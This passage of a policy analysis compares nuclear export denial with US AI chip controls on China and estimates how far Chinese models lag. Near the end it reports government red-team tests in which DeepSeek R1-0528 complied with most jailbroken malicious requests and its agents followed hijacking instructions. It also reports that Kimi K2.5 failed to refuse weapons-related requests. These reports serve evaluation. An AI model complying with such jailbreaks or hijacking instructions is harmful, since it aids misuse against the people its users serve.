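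Kemp accepts that technology was a real barrier until the 1970s and 1980s. He also thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because they could not run a research programme well, a weakness that technology controls can make worse. Most countries that mastered centrifuges never built a nuclear weapon, which he attributes mainly to their security and their ties with other states.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that states were much more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if a capable state had helped them with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants. Twelve states received such help between 1945 and 2000. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, Kroenig estimated that it multiplied a state's risk of acquiring the bomb by about eight, and by about four among the 18 states with weapons programmes.

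These figures are rough, because only nine states acquired the bomb in that period, six of them without this kind of help. Kroenig's standard error for the first estimate implies a range from about 2 to 28 times the risk. Suppliers may also have picked states that would have succeeded anyway, although the estimated effect grew when he compared recipients with similar states that had received no help.

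Kemp and Kroenig can both be right, because help saves time even for a state that could manage alone. Kroenig describes how Iraq spent the 1980s failing with centrifuges and three other enrichment methods before it settled on a fifth. In his data, a substantial industrial base multiplied a state's risk of acquiring the bomb by about 31, far more than foreign help did. Denial should therefore work better against a state like Libya than against one with China's factories and engineers.

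Researchers disagree more sharply about civilian technology. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that nuclear power programmes rarely have this effect. He lists 28 states that had power programmes and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 states that did pursue weapons between 1954 and 2009, only five had started a power programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

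Miller argues that importing civil technology makes a state easier to watch and more vulnerable to sanctions. Intelligence agencies can track foreign sales, and reactors usually come with inspectors. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most could not easily replace a supplier that cut them off. The United States used this dependence in 1978, when it made nuclear exports conditional on inspection of all the recipient's nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

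The researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. Kroenig looked at equipment that leads almost directly to a bomb, Fuhrmann at civil agreements of every kind, and Miller at power reactors. A civil agreement may train scientists or supply a research reactor without leading to a power programme, so it can bring the skills with less of the dependence. Together, the findings support withholding the most dangerous equipment and supplying the rest under inspection more than they support cutting a state off from everything.

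Foreign intelligence agencies could miss weapons programmes in states that stayed outside the civil nuclear trade. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and Miller thinks it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

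### India and Pakistan

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and refused to open all its facilities to inspection, so after 1978 it could not buy American nuclear technology or fuel.

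India responded by building its own industry. Its engineers finished a Canadian-designed reactor in Rajasthan and then developed a series of reactors from the design. In the 1980s the government planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it ended up with about 2,700. Shortages of money and uranium also contributed to the shortfall. The weapons programme survived, and India tested five more devices in 1998. The 24 years between the first test and these are a poor measure of what denial achieved, because Indian leaders chose not to test for much of that time.

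In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rule without requiring it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or give up its weapons. In return, India agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection. By then, international inspectors had never entered most of the reactors India had built itself. Exclusion had therefore deprived outsiders of decades of visibility into India's nuclear programme. It also ended on much softer terms than the original ones, so another excluded state could reasonably conclude that holding out works.

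It is harder to say whether isolation made Indian reactors less safe. In 1993, turbine blades broke at the Narora power station and started a fire that cut off the station's electricity for hours. The physicist M. V. Ramana, who studies India's nuclear programme, has written that General Electric had warned the Indian turbine manufacturer about the blade design in 1989, and that the operator did not act on the warning. That safety information got through despite the embargo, but one accident cannot show whether other warnings did.

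Pakistan had a much weaker industrial base and relied more on outsiders. In 1974 France began helping it with a reprocessing plant that international inspectors would have monitored, but France withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan had meanwhile started a secret enrichment programme using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands. According to Kroenig, China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first weapon to 1990.

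American pressure thus blocked the French reprocessing plant, which inspectors could have monitored, while Pakistan's secret program continued out of their view. Denial did not create the secrecy, however, because Pakistan had chosen the secret route before France withdrew. A working reprocessing plant would also have given Pakistan a second source of bomb material. Nobody knows how many years the loss of the plant delayed its program.

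Pakistan later became a supplier itself. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A state outside the group of suppliers has little reason to enforce its rules. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) explains the spread of nuclear weapons through the interaction of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the states that block sales. The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes blocked sales together, but China was willing to supply Pakistan with what other countries would not.

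### Sharing safety technology with rivals

A government that denies a rival weapons technology can still offer it safety technology. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States developed these locks and shared information about them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who has also worked on nuclear arms control, described this on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026) and said both governments wanted to prevent theft and unauthorised launches, even while they opposed each other on most other things.

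The United States did not share its coded warhead locks with China or Pakistan. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a common interest in safety was not enough for the United States to give other nuclear powers this kind of help. The general idea of a coded lock is easy to pass on, but modern locks are part of the weapon's design, so helping another country build them takes practical knowledge and may expose secrets on both sides. Scientists could do this only where they had already worked together and built trust. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes that a lack of earlier contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

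If Ding is right, exclusion can do harm years later by preventing those relationships from forming. A government can restrict weapons technology and still maintain such relationships, as civil nuclear power shows. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, power and civil safety after their political opening in the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer and eager to learn. They opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, reports that rivalry has since derailed official engagement there, though experts from both sides still meet.

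In a profile by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, Ding says China went on to achieve a remarkable safety record in civil nuclear power and aviation. Foreign suppliers and regulators were closely involved in both industries, which fits the view that inclusion improves safety. But China's government also had its own strong reasons to prevent reactor accidents and air crashes, and nobody can observe how Chinese reactors would have performed without foreign involvement.

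Safety help can also increase risk. RAND reports that American officials feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks, and that this would raise the overall risk. Whether that fear was justified depends on how good the locks are. If a lock cut the chance of unauthorised use by 80% for each day that a weapon is ready to fire, Pakistan would have to keep its weapons ready for five times as many days to cancel the benefit. If the lock cut the chance by only 20%, 25% more days would be enough. The real thresholds are lower, because readiness also makes it easier to launch deliberately on a false alarm, which no lock prevents.

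The objection is therefore strongest against help that makes a dangerous technology slightly safer and much more usable. RAND sees a similar danger in AI because armed forces are more likely to rely on a system they think they can control. It also notes that some safety methods directly improve capability. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers can make it follow whatever values the trainer prefers.

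### China and American space cooperation

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed near its launch site, and American companies helped investigate the failure. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1999 that their advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could also benefit Chinese missiles. Congress placed satellites under arms export rules, which effectively stopped China from launching American ones. Since 2011 a clause in NASA's budget, the Wolf Amendment, has barred the agency from working bilaterally with China without special permission. The amendment does not specify what China could do to end the ban.

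China sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. Shut out of the International Space Station, it completed its own station in 2022, and in 2024 it brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. Exclusion did not prevent China from building a capable space programme. It may have slowed the programme, but nobody can say by how much, because there is no comparable China that had access to American technology.

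Evidence about safety is again thin. Between 2020 and 2022, the core stages of four large Chinese rockets fell back to Earth uncontrolled, but this happened because of how China designed and flew the rockets, and American cooperation might not have changed that. The ban has allowed some contact on safety. In 2021, NASA exchanged orbital data with China's space agency to reduce the risk of their spacecraft colliding at Mars.

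### Guarding chips like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the nuclear experience to AI, calling on governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are hard to make. The paper argues that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the yield of a bomb. It cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can license each sale, inspect data centres and supervise the disposal of old stock.

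Chips are easier to guard than uranium in one respect, because manufacturers can build controls into them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that use signal delays to determine which country they are in and stop working if someone moves them to a forbidden one.

The comparison between AI chips and nuclear technology is weakest on civilian demand. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, so suppliers can sell fuel and withhold bomb material. A small country that builds its own enrichment plant also attracts suspicion, since it could buy fuel more cheaply. AI chips have no similar dividing line. The same chips can run a medical chatbot or train a system for cyberattacks, and a large order may mean only that a company has many customers. Denying chips therefore harms the excluded country's civilian economy much more than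 denying enrichment technology does, and gives the country a stronger commercial reason to make its own.

A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it is the machine that makes the dangerous product. But Kemp's history of centrifuges, in which controls failed, may be a poor guide to chip controls because advanced chips are much harder to make. A modest workshop can make a 1960s centrifuge, while advanced chips need some of the most complex factories in the world. Kemp also stressed that the technology for making a bomb has stood still while states' abilities have grown. AI chips keep improving, so a country that learns to make this year's chip may still be years behind when it succeeds.

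How much protection denial gives depends on the danger. A military advantage depends on being ahead of a rival, and denial can preserve it for as long as the leading technology keeps improving. Helping someone make a pathogen requires a fixed level of capability, as making a bomb does. As developers learn to get more from each chip, the computing power needed to reach that level falls, and denial gives less protection, as happened with centrifuges.

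The analogy is weakened further because model weights can be copied. A thief who steals enriched uranium gets a fixed amount of material and leaves the owner's inventory short, whereas one who copies a model's weights can keep making copies and leaves nothing missing. Chip controls would still limit how many copies the thief could run, but they could not recover the model.

Nuclear denial also came with a bargain. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that gave up nuclear weapons kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. American civil nuclear agreements still work this way, as the New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains. The partner gets American technology and in exchange accepts inspections and agrees not to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material without consent.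 CNAS, in its June 2026 study of proliferation, credits treaties and American security commitments to allies, as well as barriers, with keeping the number of nuclear states low. The success of nuclear controls is therefore weak evidence for chip controls on their own, although some proposals would add a similar bargain.

The nuclear system also relied on the two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, working together to keep weapons from everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues follow that model in proposing to withhold chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the United States and China to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. Current US controls instead target China.

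On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the host, Sebastian Mallaby, argued that by treating China as the adversary in 2022, Washington may have lost a partner in keeping AI from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replied that managing the technology jointly would have been far riskier than keeping a large American lead. He doubted that China would have cooperated in good faith, because its leaders see arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

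Gheorghe's account of joint blocking supports Mallaby's view that it helps to have the main rival inside the system, since Pakistan got its bomb design from a state outside it. But Washington and Moscow began to cooperate only after both had nuclear arsenals and neither could prevent the other's. Their example therefore does not show that a leading state can win a rival's help while still hoping to keep the technology to itself.

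## How far denial has slowed AI development in China

The US controls on China since 2022 are the only real test so far of how long a chip embargo can delay a country's AI development. China has far less computing power than the United States, and its own factories are unlikely to make up the difference this decade, yet its best models have trailed American ones by only months. Any assessment of what denial has achieved has to explain how Chinese developers stayed so close with so few chips.

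### How much compute China has

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides the number of calculations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. The measure relies on manufacturers' specifications and ignores memory and software. It probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips, whose software is less mature.

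Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. These estimates come from customs records and production data, so they show where chips end up, not who uses them. The database of chip owners credits rented chips to the cloud company and leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks supply about a third of China's compute. China's chips are also less concentrated, and the largest training runs need many connected chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

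China's own production is even further behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip is also more than six times as powerful, so Huawei's output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the estimate's range.

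Epoch AI calculated Huawei's figure by adding up the company's memory supplies, mainly of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and is now the main bottleneck. About a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Other estimates give different figures but a shortfall of similar scale. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of all US production, not just Nvidia's, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), Senate testimony in favour of stronger controls. The US commerce secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The secretary may have left out chips built around foreign parts, which made up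 much of Huawei's output.

The shortage is partly China's own choice, since it rejected the H200 chips that Washington's January 2026 rule could have allowed in. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the loosened rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Three million H200s would have given China more compute than it can make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Beijing might have accepted the chips if it had trusted the supply to last, so denial may still be an indirect cause of the shortage.

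### How far behind the models are

To express the capability gap in months, researchers usually find when American models first reached the level of a new Chinese one. Using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

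The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on how it is measured as well as on which models are compared. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145.1, a level American models had passed about seven months earlier. But the best American model available at the time was only 5.3 points ahead, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, 5.3 points is about four and a half months. Kimi's score is also uncertain, and at the bottom of its range the model would be almost 11 months behind.

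In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another leading Chinese developer, and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task increases with the model's capability and decreases with the task's difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal. CAISI then finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit the results.

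DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro only about two months behind, and they differ from CAISI's estimate because of the choice of tests. On three school mathematics competitions, the model scored 96% or 97%, within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was much wider on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private programming test, 46% to 79% on abstract reasoning and 32% to 71% on hacking challenges. Tests on which both models score close to 100% cannot show which is more capable, and developers can prepare for public tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible, although it is an agency of the US government, which is competing with China.

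Gaps measured in percentages are even harder to interpret. *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) gives Stanford University's figure of 2.7% in April. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a "record-low" gap of 6% in June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reports a record low of about 3% in October. These figures are hard to convert into time because a few percentage points can represent a short delay on an easy test and a long one on a hard test.

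The disagreement was sharpest over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had "all but erased" the American lead, after it topped a ranking for designing web pages and other user interfaces. The analyst scaling01 reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that, on the 35 tests Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 but the newer Fable 5 on only 12. British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

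Estimates of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones agree fairly well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that Chinese model with American ones from four to six months earlier. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute found the gap in hacking was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and had since narrowed. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put that model at least four months behind and probably six.

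| Source | Models compared | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best US and Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Open-weight models in hacking, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
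| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

A shorter lag in months can still mean a large difference in capability. Mowshowitz writes that "the months are denser now", and Epoch AI's figures support him. The four-month lag in 2026 corresponded to 8 points on Epoch's index, a gain that would have taken nearly seven months at the earlier pace. The lag may therefore have shortened mainly because the frontier sped up. More recently, it may have started to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

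### How much of the gap comes from denial

The delay that denial has caused is the present gap minus the gap that would exist if China could buy any chip it wanted. Nobody can observe that second gap, and Epoch AI's comparison begins after the controls did, so it provides no baseline from before them. American companies also had an early start and more money. The French company Mistral faced no US chip controls, yet its Medium 3 model of May 2025 was about eight months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Mistral is smaller than the leading Chinese companies, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a developer can lag by this much without chip controls.

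The gap between Chinese and American models would probably be wider if denial had been complete, but a rough calculation suggests that Chinese developers have also made up for much of their shortage of compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the compute that went into GPT-5. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the computing needs of large models double every 6 to 10 months, so if capability depended only on training compute, a sixteenfold difference, or four doublings, would have put the Chinese model 24 to 40 months behind. It was about seven months behind. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but even a large error would leave most of the difference between the expected and actual lag unexplained.

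Chinese developers have compensated for denial with more efficient algorithms, distillation, chips rented abroad and domestically made chips. Denial looks more effective if they would have taken these measures anyway, because China would then have been less far behind without it. If denial prompted the measures, they have already offset some of the delay it caused.

DeepSeek used more efficient algorithms to train its V3 model with about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and the March 2025 version of V3 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and training on synthetic data, and argues that AI has outgrown controls based on hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says the scarcity of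 chips probably encouraged many of these innovations.

Developers with plenty of chips want efficiency too, since it lets them do more with the same hardware. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model trained with 4.9 × 10²⁴ calculations, which scored 139.6. DeepSeek's V3.1, from the same month, scored 138.5 with 3.6 × 10²⁴. Alibaba's July model scored 145.3 with about as much compute as OpenAI's. These compute totals leave out any compute a developer used on larger models whose outputs it reused.

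CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost users less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Chinese developers are therefore very efficient, but not uniquely so, and much of their progress would probably have come without the controls. The best evidence that the controls drove some of this progress would be techniques that work around specific limits in the chips sold to China, such as the H800's slower connections. If unconstrained laboratories found the same techniques at the same time, the controls were probably not the cause.

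Efficiency does not cancel a shortage of chips in any case. American laboratories can copy published methods and apply them to far more hardware.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save a developer much of the cost of research. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale without permission. Observers disagree about how much it contributes to Chinese models. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled", while researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, say there is no evidence for the accusation.

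Any developer that is behind has reason to use distillation, so it would probably have happened without chip controls, although a chip shortage makes the computing power it saves more valuable. Comparing Chinese companies with trailing developers elsewhere that can buy chips freely would help test this. There is some evidence that distillation matters to Chinese developers. Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.2, missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy from, so it is better for staying close to the leader than for taking the lead.

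Chinese companies can rent abroad the chips they cannot import. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million are available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* There is no good public estimate of the share that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to find out, Washington would need to require cloud companies to identify their customers. According to Feith, a gap in the rules also apparently let Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, until the Commerce Department clarified in May 2026 that they needed a licence.

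A US rule in effect since 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. The company is particularly exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). Z.AI's delayed flagship model could slip into 2027 under the same rule.

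How much a longer release interval widens the gap depends on how much progress each new model brings. If each brings twice as much as before, Moonshot's newest model will on average be three months older, but the underlying gap will not grow. If each brings only the usual amount, Moonshot will progress at half its former speed and fall another six months behind every year. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, although the rule allows licences.

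Of the four responses, renting chips abroad is the one that denial most clearly caused. Companies everywhere rent computing power, but Chinese companies had a special reason to look abroad for chips they could not buy at home. The new rule offers an unusually good test. If Chinese releases slow over the next year while those of other followers do not, rented chips were keeping the gap smaller. The Business Times has reported that data centres in Asia are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand. The hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% from its level at the end of October, though other things could explain a drop of that size.

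Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, measured by chip specifications, and attributes the change to a pause in Nvidia's exports. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Withholding finished chips thus gave Chinese designers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

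Withholding chipmaking machines has slowed China's production of advanced AI chips. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was due to receive its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuits. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller says he thinks that without the controls, SMIC would have bought many more of them with state support and become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. Better tools would also have helped China make high-bandwidth memory.

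Estimating how far denial has slowed China requires an informed judgement about what would have happened without it, but older kinds of chip provide a useful comparison. China has freely bought the tools to make them, and its expansion in that market has led Western companies to invest less. In advanced chips, by contrast, Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030. China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls, and Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without any comparable embargo. Denying chips has probably increased demand for Chinese designs, while denying tools has limited how many chips China can make. A coalition that withheld chips but kept selling the tools would increase that demand without limiting production.

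### Slower training and less deployment

A shortage of compute can delay the training of a new model or limit how many people and programs can use a finished one. Chinese executives have complained about both. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Wang Qi, an executive at the internet company Tencent, suggested in 2025 that a lack of chips could slow the adoption of AI by limiting the supply of compute or raising its price. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies or excuse a delay, so their companies' actions are better evidence.

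The evidence is clearest for deployment. DeepSeek restricted access to its R1 model in 2025, presumably because it could not meet demand. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new users because it lacked computing power, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Miller concluded in 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvement in the models but might have limited their use. He also noted reports that as many as 80% of China's AI chips were idle, often because state-owned companies ran data centres badly, so denial does not explain every shortage of working compute.

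The delays at Z.AI and the warning from Moonshot suggest that training is now suffering too. Chinese-made chips may ease the constraints on deployment before those on training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains that Huawei's chips compete better at running models than at training them. Huawei also designed one version of its latest chip for processing users' prompts.

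Slower training reduces risk by delaying when a developer first has a dangerous model. Less deployment reduces dangers that depend on scale, such as large cyberattacks, use across an entire army, or thousands of AI agents doing AI research. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNAS report, says the report found that leading Chinese models can support intelligence analysis and war planning, but that energy use and slow responses have kept the armed forces from using them widely.

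A shortage of chips for running AI models does little to stop a criminal who needs only a few good answers about a pathogen. It does even less when the developer publishes the model's weights, because people elsewhere can then run the model on their own chips. A company that cannot serve all its customers may have an extra reason to publish weights, though Chinese companies also publish them to win users. How these models are tested for safety therefore matters as much as when they are released.

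### How the value of delay depends on timelines

A delay of several months could be valuable if dangerous AI is near and the coalition's developers and governments use the time to find weaknesses and prepare defences before a rival has the same capability. If the danger is a decade away, a few months make little difference. It matters more whether China will by then make its own chips and no longer be constrained by the coalition's controls.

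Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) describes an argument for controls by Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. They argue that if AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence, rivals will find the technology hard to imitate quickly, so the United States should tighten controls at every step of the chip supply chain. Brookings accepts that reasoning but reaches the opposite conclusion, because it argued in February 2026 that progress had reached a plateau. Strict controls would therefore, in its view, leave China's market to Chinese chipmakers for little benefit.

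Newer results contradict the claim about a plateau. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, scored 261 points above Opus 4.6, released that February. A 200-point lead means roughly three times the odds of solving a task. The conditional part of the argument still holds, which is that the longer dangerous capability takes to arrive, the more harm a policy that speeds up China's chip industry could do.

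Epoch AI does not expect China to make its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030. It forecasts that even if China smuggled in ten times as much memory as its usable domestic supply, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028. A coalition could therefore probably still impose a substantial chip shortage until around 2030. The shortage could also matter more as AI takes over AI research, because a laboratory with fewer chips could run fewer automated researchers and might fall further behind each year.

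The forecast is much less certain after 2030, because Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its older manufacturing. Selling China chips now might slow that effort by taking customers from Huawei, but it would also shorten the delay that denial causes. A government that expects dangerous AI before 2030 has good reason to accept the risk that China later becomes self-sufficient, while one that expects it in the late 2030s has more reason to keep China dependent, since it could still use that dependence to bargain over safety.

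## Safety practice among excluded developers and among the leaders

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that a close race between the United States and China would weaken safety in both countries. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind them, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants Washington to close the gaps in the chip controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI. It thinks these measures could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, up from several months today.

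The same measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and help the company sell abroad. This commercial interest is a reason to check the argument against evidence from other sources, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied the sharing of nuclear locks, replied in his ChinAI newsletter with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He is not convinced that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and he calls for more research on the question. He also expects tighter chip controls to damage cooperation with China on safety, though he accepts that the controls might be worth it.

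Ding's evidence is a result from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which extra competitors can lower risk if each team knows only its own capability. That result is about the number of competitors, not the size of the lead, so it does little to answer Anthropic. Anthropic offers no evidence that developers took more care when the gap was wider. Most of its evidence is instead about how careful Chinese developers are now.

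### How Chinese developers test and protect their models

Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Laboratories may run tests without publishing the results, so this count measures their openness more than their caution.

In September 2025 the US government's CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests and the American models to 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American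 models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their work.

Part of the difference may come from how CAISI ran the test. As TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, the agency ran DeepSeek's published weights itself, which leaves out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its online service. This is a fair way to measure what a criminal could do with the model, because he can download the same weights, but a less fair way to measure how much care DeepSeek takes with its own users. Comparing DeepSeek only with gpt-oss, the American model in the test that also has published weights, would show how much the filters matter.

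CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Even so, filters and politics are unlikely to fully explain such a wide gap.

Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 of a more recent Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The assessors found that it failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did, but Anthropic does not give the rates.

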